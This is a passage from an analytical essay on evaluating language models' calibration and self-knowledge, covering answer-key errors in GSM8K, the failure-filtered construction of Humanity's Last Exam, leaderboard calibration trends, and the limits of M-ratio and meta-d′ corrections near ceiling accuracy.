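Errors in a test's answer key remain even as models make fewer mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. That is about the same as the failure rates in the GSM8K results above.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes ten real errors, all with lower confidence than any right answer. Its true AUROC is 1. Now suppose that 20 of its right answers are marked wrong because the key is wrong, and that its confidence on them is no different from its confidence on other right answers. A third of the marked errors are real and rank below every right answer. The other two-thirds rank below a right answer only half the time. The measured AUROC is

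(10/30) × 1 + (20/30) × 0.5 = 0.67

If a share f of the answers marked as errors are actually correct, and the true AUROC is A, the measured AUROC is (1 − f)A + 0.5f. The table holds the number of these false errors fixed at 20.

| Real errors | False share of marked errors | Measured AUROC if the true value is 1 | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
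| 50 | 29% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The true value is 0.8 in every row, so the decline in the last column doesn't mean that models lose self-knowledge as they improve. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the number of false errors would grow in proportion.

The calculation assumes that false errors are unrelated to confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors move the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring one way of measuring confidence over another, but that errors related to confidence can raise or lower it. If the wrong keys are on easy questions, the model may be most confident in the answers marked wrong. If all 20 false errors had higher confidence than every other answer, the AUROC in the example would be 0.33. If they were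 on ambiguous questions where the model was unsure, the AUROC could be 1, and it would have been nearly 1 with GPT-6 Sol and the hip-fracture question.

Grading can cause the same problem even when the answer key is correct. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading free-text answers and found that several common ones depended on the length of the answer, as some measures of confidence also do. Under those graders, using answer length as the confidence score did about as well as established methods, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Faulty grades had already changed the ranking of the models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* In a further check of 630 answers, 18.4% of those the improved grader still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

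GSM8K is the best-studied case. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 of its test questions to a range of models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 for being contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answer to one more. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On the remaining 274 questions, o1 made two errors and o3-mini made one, both less than 1%. In the Scale AI test, the same two models appeared to fail nearly 4% of the time. The questions and prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that most of their 4% calibration error came from faulty questions and grading rather than overconfidence.

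Researchers can look for wrong answer keys with the item response curves described earlier. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. For each question, they tested whether the results better fit a curve on which stronger models are marked right more often or one on which stronger models are marked wrong more often. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 questions that best fit the second pattern had wrong labels. Land and Bikel also found that mistakes in GSM8K had passed unchanged into later tests built from it.

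When strong models disagree with the answer key, that is a reason to check the question but not proof that the key is wrong, because models can share a mistake. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspect questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For only one was there independent evidence that the key was wrong. Researchers who drop every such question may remove some of the model's few real errors and make it look more reliable than it is.

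Checking errors by hand takes little work when a model rarely fails. In the worked example, it means reading the 30 answers marked wrong rather than all 1,000. The check misses faulty questions on which the model agrees with the key, and checking once may not be enough. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid questions in GSM8K that an earlier systematic revision had missed. Even a perfect check removes only the bias. The example would be left with ten real errors, and o1 has only two on the cleaned GSM8K questions, too few for a useful AUROC.

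## Studies in which models almost always failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI compiled to be too hard for the best models of 2024. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. About three-quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. HLE is the best-known test of self-assessment on questions that models almost always fail, because the organisers report each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. They kept only questions that leading models had already failed, which affects what the calibration error means.

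### The filter and the first results

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. They also tried text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who chose the final set.

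The researchers then ran eight models on the finished test, prompting each to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the official one and extracted the confidence score. If a response contained no score, the researchers told o3-mini to record 100%, which heavily penalizes a model that is usually wrong. Calibration error here is the same measure as in the GSM8K study.

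| Model | Part of the filter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text only) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

Phan and colleagues concluded that the models failed to recognise when questions were beyond them. Scale Labs, on its public leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam*, calls accuracy below 10% with calibration error above 80% strong evidence of confabulation, meaning that models make up answers and present them as fact.

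o1 was clearly overconfident. Its average confidence was 93%, but its accuracy was 8%. With 2,500 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is about half a point. o1 is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the claim.

### Why lower confidence improves the score

A low calibration error on HLE is much harder to interpret than a high one. When o3 had an error of 34%, far lower than earlier models, Han and colleagues compared it with a baseline that kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100.

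| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

Random confidence scores did much better than those of three of the four models, and o3's scores were not significantly better than random. Han and colleagues found that o3 spread its confidence almost evenly across the scale, with no clear link between confidence and accuracy. It did better than o1 mostly because it stated lower confidence.

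Because nearly every answer is wrong, stating lower confidence brings a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy. Random confidence averages 50%, which is 42 points above an accuracy of 8%, while o1's average is 85 points above it. Four hypothetical models, each with 8% accuracy, show that a smaller gap has little to do with recognising mistakes.

| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
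|---|---|---|
| 100% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 86% | 1 |
| Always 93% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Random, 0% to 100% | 51% | 0.5 |
| Always 8% | 0% | 0.5 |

Calibration error is lowest for a model that states the same confidence every time and highest for the model that perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

At 8% accuracy, random confidence should give an error of 51%, but Han and colleagues report 45%. Their 83% for o1 is also slightly too low, because this kind of average can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 85 points. The scoring code may leave out some answers. Whatever the reason, differences of a few points between models mean little.

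*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two extreme cases that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. In the first, a model gets every question wrong and always reports 0% confidence, so it has no calibration error although everything it tells the user is false. In the second, the model still reports 0% confidence but gets every question right, so its calibration error is 100% although it never invents anything.

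"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 50%, a model that answers every question and gets 8% right loses an average of 0.84 points per question. This penalises overconfidence, but a model that always declines would average 0, and one that answered exactly the questions it could get right would average only 0.08. On a test this hard, the scoring therefore gives a model almost no reward for knowing which few of its answers are right.

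An AUROC would measure that knowledge directly, and HLE is large enough to estimate one even at 8% accuracy, because o1 had about 200 right answers. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.02. But Phan and colleagues attribute the accuracy that remains after filtering to noise, including inconsistent guesses that happen to be right, so a low AUROC could come from luck rather than poor self-knowledge.

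Comparing HLE with an easy test can show how much a model lowers its confidence on harder questions, which neither test can show alone. From GSM8K to HLE, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points but its average confidence fell by only seven, a sensitivity ratio of 0.08. The ratio was 0.05 for o3-mini, 0.28 for o4-mini and 0.38 for o3. So o3 lowered its confidence on the harder test more than the other models did, relative to its drop in accuracy, and wasn't just less confident about everything. It still seemed unable to tell which HLE questions it had answered correctly.

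### Higher accuracy explains most of the later improvement

The strongest models no longer fail almost every question on *Humanity's Last Exam*. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. By December 2026, the leader had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Calibration error has roughly halved since o1, but it is unclear whether models have become better at judging their answers or have just got more of them right.

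If a model is overconfident by a similar amount on all its answers, its calibration error is about its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding its accuracy to its calibration error therefore gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. For the four models in Han and colleagues' table, this estimate is within three points of the published average confidence. The table below applies the same calculation to newer models, some of them named in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

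| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

If the leading model had kept o1's average confidence of 93%, its higher accuracy alone would have lowered its calibration error to about 38%. Its actual error is 39%, so the score is no evidence of better self-knowledge.

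The same holds for the leaderboard as a whole. Scale Labs lists accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% average 6% accuracy and 80% calibration error, while the 11 with accuracy above 30% average 41% accuracy and 45% calibration error. Accuracy is 35 points higher in the second group and calibration error is 35 points lower, which is what would happen if both groups were equally confident. The sum of the two scores, which roughly estimates average confidence, is 86% for both groups and 79% for the 20 models in between. The sum probably overstates the average confidence of the most accurate models, because their overconfidence is likely to vary more from answer to answer, so some of them may be a little more cautious than the least accurate models.

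At least one model improved in a way that accuracy can't explain. The model in second place is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 31 points lower, so its confidence must be much closer to its accuracy. But a model that reported 67% confidence on every question would get the same two scores, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether this model reports higher confidence when its answers are right.

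People read calibration error on HLE as a measure of safety. The Center for AI Safety averages it with five other tests into a Risk Index for leading models, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. An overconfident model can lower its calibration error by learning more chemistry or by subtracting 30 points from every confidence report.

### What selecting on failure does to calibration

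A test made of past failures can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 questions, a model has a 95% pass rate on 800, a 50% pass rate on 100 and a 5% pass rate on the other 100. Suppose also that its stated confidence on each question equals its pass rate.

The model tries each question once, and the researcher keeps those it fails. On average, that leaves 40 of the easy questions, 50 of the middling ones and 95 of the hard ones, or 185 in all. The model's average confidence on them is

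(40 × 95% + 50 × 50% + 95 × 5%) / 185 = 37%

The researcher kept only questions that the model got wrong on one attempt, so its accuracy on that attempt is zero and it looks 37 points overconfident. On a fresh attempt at the same questions, it would get 37% right and the gap would disappear, because the gap came entirely from selecting questions on which the model had been unlucky.

Phan and colleagues scored a new run rather than the one used for filtering. This should remove most of this effect for o1, whose answers vary from run to run. They ran the other models in the filter at temperature 0 on the final test. If they also used temperature 0 during filtering, a new run would often repeat the old wrong answer, and some of the effect would remain.

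But bad luck can't produce calibration errors above 80%. Requiring several failures removes most of the questions that a model fails only by chance. In the example, requiring four independent failures would leave about 88 questions, with an average pass rate of 8%. A model whose stated confidence matched its pass rates would average about 8% confidence on them, so even if it got every question wrong, it would look only about eight points overconfident.

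A lack of discrimination has a much larger effect. Suppose the model can't tell the questions apart and always reports 81.5%, its average pass rate over the whole pool. It is then perfectly calibrated on the pool. The table shows the results of fresh attempts at the questions left after filtering.

| Failures required | Questions left | Fresh accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
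| None | 1,000 | 81.5% | 0 |
| One | 185 | 37% | 45 |
| Two | 117 | 16% | 65 |
| Four | 88 | 8% | 73 |

After four failures, this model looks almost as overconfident as the first models on HLE, and new attempts don't help. Phan and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to recognise questions beyond their abilities still holds, because this model has exactly that flaw. But a gap of 80 points on HLE doesn't show that a model is overconfident by anything like 80 points on the questions people normally ask.

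About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got past the filter, so each filtering model must have failed roughly a fifth of the attempts or more. If o1 had failed exactly a fifth, and had been as confident on the whole pool as on the final test, it would have been about 13 points overconfident on the pool, compared with 85 on the final test. Its overconfidence on the pool could have been higher, since o1 may have failed many questions that other models answered.

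The effect on models outside the filter depends on how much their failures overlap with those of the models in it. In the example, a new model with the same overall ability but completely unrelated mistakes would still pass 81.5% of the selected questions. Actual models from the same period failed many of the same questions. Grok 2 was not used in the filter but scored 3.0%, lower than three of the four models that were. The best later models now answer about half the questions correctly, so much of that shared difficulty has gone. It may return in HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the test. In September 2026, its organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which will tend to raise the calibration error of any overconfident model.

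Even recent models consistently fail some questions. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson's *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset* analyses the answers of 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, to 513 text-only questions. All 29 models failed the same 85 questions. If each question had five options and the models guessed independently, we would expect only about one question in the whole set that every model failed. Questions with more options would raise that number, but 85 suggests that the models share misconceptions, or that some official answers are wrong.

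### Faulty questions survive the filter

A question with a wrong official answer gets through the filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed. If 30 of the 1,000 questions in the example had wrong answers in the key, they would be 3% of the pool but about 26% of the questions left after four failures. Human review should catch some of these errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 300 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

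In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. For text-only questions where the question or the official answer changed, they compared seven models' scores before and after the revision. The table shows four of these models and the average of all seven.

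| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70% | 28% |
| Average of seven models | 14% | 48% | 71% | 37% |

On these questions, accuracy rose by 34 points and calibration error fell by the same amount, so about half the apparent miscalibration came from faults in the test. Across all the text-only questions, accuracy rose by nine points and calibration error fell by nine. The ratio of the two accuracy increases implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected the score.

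These figures may overstate the improvement. Zhai and colleagues showed earlier model answers to the AI systems that proposed some of the repairs, which could have pulled the new official answers towards the answers models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and they also worked from two independent sets of human repairs. When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, which is a small sign that models had detected some of the faults.

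Faulty questions don't account for all of the overconfidence. If a quarter of HLE's questions were faulty and o1 had been right on all of them, its accuracy would still have been only about 33%, 60 percentage points below its confidence. GPT-5.2 still had a calibration error of 28% on the repaired questions, where it was right about half the time.

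## Whether a statistical correction can replace choosing the tasks

Researchers could keep the tasks they have and correct the score for difficulty, instead of looking for tasks that a model sometimes fails. Psychologists developed such corrections because people's confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better on easier tasks. The best known is the M-ratio. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressed models, states that the M-ratio "normalises for task difficulty". If that were true at every level of difficulty, researchers could test a model's self-assessment on any tasks.

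### How meta-d′ and the M-ratio work

The M-ratio comes from signal detection theory, which describes tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. In the theory, each review gives the model some evidence, x. The values of x follow one bell curve for positive reviews and another, with a lower mean, for negative ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when x is above a threshold.

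The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the model can do the task. Researchers can't observe x, but they can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and F is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on the bell curve. If the model favours neither answer, d′ values of 1, 2, 3 and 4.65 correspond to accuracies of 69%, 84%, 93% and 99%.

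Evidence near the threshold could easily have come from either kind of review, so an ideal observer reports more confidence the further x lies from the threshold. How well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on d′. Fleming and Lau point out that when d′ is zero, every right answer is a lucky guess, and nobody could tell it from a wrong one. As d′ increases, the ideal observer's AUROC rises from 0.66 at 69% accuracy to 0.80 at 84%, 0.90 at 93% and 0.98 at 99%. An AUROC of 0.80 could therefore mean perfect use of the evidence on a harder task or poor use of it on an easier one. The two-level model described earlier kept the same AUROC at every accuracy only because the way it reported confidence stayed fixed, which is unlikely when tasks become easier.

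Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe a measure called meta-d′ that takes this into account. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Count how often the model gives each level of confidence on right and wrong answers, separately for its "positive" and "negative" answers.
2. Calculate d′ and the threshold from the answers alone.
3. Work out the confidence pattern that ideal observers with different values of d′ would produce, keeping the threshold in the same relative position.
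4. Find the ideal observer whose pattern is closest to the model's. Its d′ is the model's meta-d′.

Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and gives high confidence to 59% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ that gave high confidence to 59% of its right answers would give it to only 14% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of 1 to match both of the model's percentages. The model's meta-d′ is therefore 1, meaning its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer that is much worse at the task.

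In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco compares meta-d′ with d′ in two ways. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 0.5 in this example, and the M-difference is meta-d′ minus d′, which is −1. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 and an M-difference of 0. Higher values are possible if the model gets more information after choosing its answer.

The M-difference is flawed because it can change with accuracy even when a model's confidence is equally useless on every task. If a model reports confidence at random, its meta-d′ is always zero, so its M-difference is −1 on a task with 69% accuracy and −3 on one with 93%. Its M-ratio is zero on both.

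### How well the correction works for people

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) tested both measures on the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments in which people answered questions and rated their confidence. The main analysis covered 1,757 people with a d′ above 0.5 and at least 400 trials of a two-choice task. Guggenmos calculated d′ from half of each person's trials and the corrected scores from the other half, so that chance error in a single estimate of d′ couldn't create a link between the two.

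For each extra unit of d′, the M-difference fell by 0.17 (standard error 0.02) and the M-ratio fell by 0.08 (standard error 0.03). At the M-ratio's rate of decline, moving from 69% to 93% accuracy would lower a typical M-ratio from 0.8 to 0.64. Part of the decline could be real, for example if people who put more effort into a task have less left for judging their answers. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the average decline, but a weak negative correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled people across studies.

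Guggenmos also reproduced the decline in simulations where random noise affected the confidence reports but not the answers. With moderate noise, the M-ratio was close to zero near chance accuracy, rose to a peak at a d′ of about 2, and then fell slightly. Each simulated person completed 10,000 trials, so small samples don't explain the pattern.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using six data sets. Five were traditional measures without a correction, and ten were ratio and difference versions of those five. The other two came from models of how people form confidence. Rahnev used three of the data sets, covering 970 people judging simple images, to test how the measures changed with difficulty. The table gives the average change from harder to easier images as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured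 in standard deviations. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

The ratio versions removed most of the effect of difficulty but overcorrected slightly, and the difference versions overcorrected more. One of the two measures based on models of confidence had an even smaller effect, 0.06, but its estimates were much noisier. Rahnev notes that noise increases the standard deviation, which makes an effect look smaller on this scale. Rahnev found no measure clearly better than the M-ratio.

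Both studies also tested whether the M-ratio gives the same person a similar score twice. With fewer than 400 trials, Guggenmos found a correlation of at most 0.6 between two sets of trials. A person's second score was, on average, no closer to their own first score than to the group's average. The two scores came from alternate trials of the same experiment, so psychologists would usually call this split-half reliability, although Guggenmos called it test–retest reliability. Rahnev found much higher split-half correlations, averaging 0.86 across the 17 measures with 100 trials, and suggested that Guggenmos's figures were lower because many of the experiments mixed different conditions.

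When Rahnev compared scores from different days, however, the M-ratio's reliability was only 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, in a single data set of 70 people. The uncorrected measures were more reliable, but d′ was also stable from day to day, so these measures may have reflected people's ability at the task. Daily variation is less of a concern for a language model, whose weights stay the same between tests and which can answer thousands of questions. But the split-half results suggest that an M-ratio from a short test can be very imprecise.

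Neither study shows whether the correction works above 95% accuracy. In 85% of the experiments in the Confidence Database, average accuracy was between 65% and 85%, and few people had a d′ above 3.1, which corresponds to about 94%. Rahnev excluded anyone with accuracy below 60% or above 95% because scores at those extremes can be unstable. If the M-ratio kept falling at the rate Guggenmos found, it would drop by another 0.12 between 94% and 99% accuracy.

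### Language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d′ to three language models from 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
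| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Medium | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Medium | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

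By AUROC, GPT-5 was much better at judging its answers on the first task than on the second, but its M-ratio was almost the same on both. The two measures can even give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio. Besides difficulty, the AUROC also varied because the models used the full confidence scale only on the first task.

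The correction can still be useful when models are rarely wrong, but only with a very long test. On the first task, the models were right roughly 94% of the time, and Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences after running simulations to estimate how many they would need. GPT-5's M-ratio had a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.89, based on roughly 1,100 errors. If the interval widens with the square root of the reduction in sample size, a test of 1,000 sentences would give about 0.71 to 1.00. A test of 200 sentences, with 11 or 12 errors, would give 0.53 to 1.19, which includes both poor and ideal use of the evidence.

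### A claim of independence from difficulty

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, claims to separate metacognition from task ability altogether. Wang, Wu and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones by pairing the right option with each wrong option, in both orders. They collected a model's answers and confidence ratings, and calculated d′ from the answers. They then searched for the d′ that would best explain the confidence ratings, requiring that higher ratings always go with higher accuracy. Their score is the second d′ divided by the first, so it is very similar to the M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean also describe the method as closely related to meta-d′ but using different terms.

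To test the claim, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight sets of questions, on subjects from school mathematics to business ethics, and measured its confidence in six ways. For each confidence measure, they calculated both their own score and the AUROC on every set, then divided each one's standard deviation across the eight sets by its average. The result was 0.005 to 0.009 for their score and 0.29 to 0.73 for the AUROC. They concluded that their score measured metacognition separately from ability at the task.

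A score can stay the same across question sets and still depend on difficulty. The paper doesn't report accuracy or d′ for each set, so readers can't tell how much difficulty varied or whether any set was close to the ceiling. A stable score could also be wrong, because a model's self-knowledge could really differ between mathematics and ethics. For example, Mistral's M-ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 across Servajean and Servajean's three tasks.

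The scores also vary less than chance alone should make them vary, even if GPT-3.5 had exactly the same M-ratio on every subject. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence, its scores on the eight sets ranged from 0.319 to 0.328, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The most precise M-ratios that Servajean and Servajean reported, each from 20,000 trials, had standard errors of about 0.017. Reducing that to 0.003 would take more than 600,000 trials per set, far more than these question sets could provide. Something in the fitting procedure may be reducing the variation.

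The AUROC figures are odd too. A standard deviation as large as 0.73 times the average is possible only if the AUROC was below 0.3 on at least one set. On that set, GPT-3.5 would have been much more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This is possible, but without the individual AUROCs readers can't rule out a mistake in the comparison. The framework gives different models different scores, with averages of 0.32 for LLaMA2, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4, so it isn't returning a constant. But the experiment doesn't show that these scores are independent of difficulty.

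### Open-ended questions

Most questions people ask a language model don't have just two possible answers. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* originally used the M-ratio on open-ended trivia questions and later withdrew that measure. The questions had no positive and negative items from which to calculate d′, so the first version treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item and confidence as the evidence. But d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the M-ratio close to 1. The small remaining differences depended almost entirely on whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones.

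The second version used the normalised score described earlier, mutual information divided by the entropy of correctness. This score doesn't require d′ and works with any number of possible answers. Cacioli tested four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 trials in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Because small samples inflate the score, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the average score from the shuffled data.

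The third version, from July 2026, corrected the faulty grades mentioned earlier. The original grader often rejected a right answer if the model had put it inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. The table shows the TriviaQA results at temperature 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with old grades | Score with corrected grades | AUROC with corrected grades |
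|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.760 |

With the corrected grades, the highest score is 1.98 times the lowest. The old grades ranked the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, which suggested that more accurate models knew less about their own mistakes. The corrected grades weakened the rank correlation between score and accuracy from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA, and it was zero on Natural Questions. Mistral's score fell by 0.122, more than the difference between first and third place in the corrected ranking. Adjusting for accuracy could not have fixed these errors, because the accuracy figures came from the same faulty grades.

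The scores do have practical value. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama 3 8B Base and by 17 for Gemma. Across the four models, a higher score went with a larger gain. But the AUROC ranked the models in the same order, so this doesn't show that dividing by the entropy helped.

The TriviaQA results could hardly test that correction, because all four models were right between 48% and 63% of the time. In that range, entropy is close to its maximum, and it differed by less than 5% between models, so dividing by it changed almost nothing. All four models scored 28% to 59% lower on Natural Questions, and their order changed, so the score still depends on the questions. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but barely affected the score for three of the four models, which is some evidence that the score is stable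 within a narrow range of accuracy. Over a wider range, the two-level model's normalised score fell by almost half as accuracy rose from 50% to 99%, although the way it assigned confidence hadn't changed.

### Why a correction can't supply missing errors

The M-ratio removes much of the effect of difficulty on two-choice tasks when accuracy is between about 70% and 90% and there are enough trials. Closer to 100% accuracy, the problem is a lack of data. The table compares an ideal observer with one whose M-ratio is 0.5. Both give high confidence to 59% of their right answers.

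| | 84% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 answers | 32 | 2 |
| Share of errors with high confidence, ideal observer | 14% | 0.05% |
| Share of errors with high confidence, M-ratio of 0.5 | 36% | 9% |
| Ideal observer's measured M-ratio if 1% of right answers are marked wrong | 0.97 | 0.30 |

At 84% accuracy, the ideal observer would make about five high-confidence errors in 200 answers and the weaker observer about 11, a difference that a test has a good chance of detecting. At 99% accuracy, each would make about two errors in 200 answers. The ideal observer would almost certainly have low confidence in both, but so would the weaker observer 82% of the time. The weaker observer would need to make about 30 errors, in about 3,000 answers, to have a 95% chance of making at least one with high confidence. A finer confidence scale would help, but the evidence would still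 come from very few errors.

The last row shows that wrong answer keys also distort the M-ratio, especially when accuracy is near 100%. At 99% accuracy, the ideal observer is highly confident in many of the right answers marked wrong, so its M-ratio falls from 1 to 0.30, which would look like very poor self-knowledge. The same mistakes barely change the M-ratio at 84% accuracy.

If a model makes no errors, d′ is infinite. Applying the half-error correction described earlier to both kinds of item makes d′ finite, but its value then depends on the length of the test. For a model that favours neither answer, 200 right answers in a row give a d′ of about 5.2, and 1,000 give about 6.2.

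Meta-d′ has a deeper problem, because its calculation requires the share of wrong answers that received high confidence. With no wrong answers, that share is zero divided by zero. Confidence on right answers can't replace it, because the method lets the boundaries between confidence levels move freely. An ideal observer with any d′ above zero could therefore reproduce whatever pattern of confidence the model showed on its right answers, so errors are needed to determine which d′ fits best.

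The M-ratio is also unreliable when accuracy is near chance, because it divides by a d′ close to zero. In Guggenmos's simulations, 400 to 600 trials gave a reliability of about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and 0.8 at 80%. Even with the correction, Guggenmos therefore recommends tasks that people get right about 80% of the time, and Rahnev recommends fairly easy tasks, with a d′ above 1, that still avoid ceiling effects.

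## How to find tasks at a model's competence boundary

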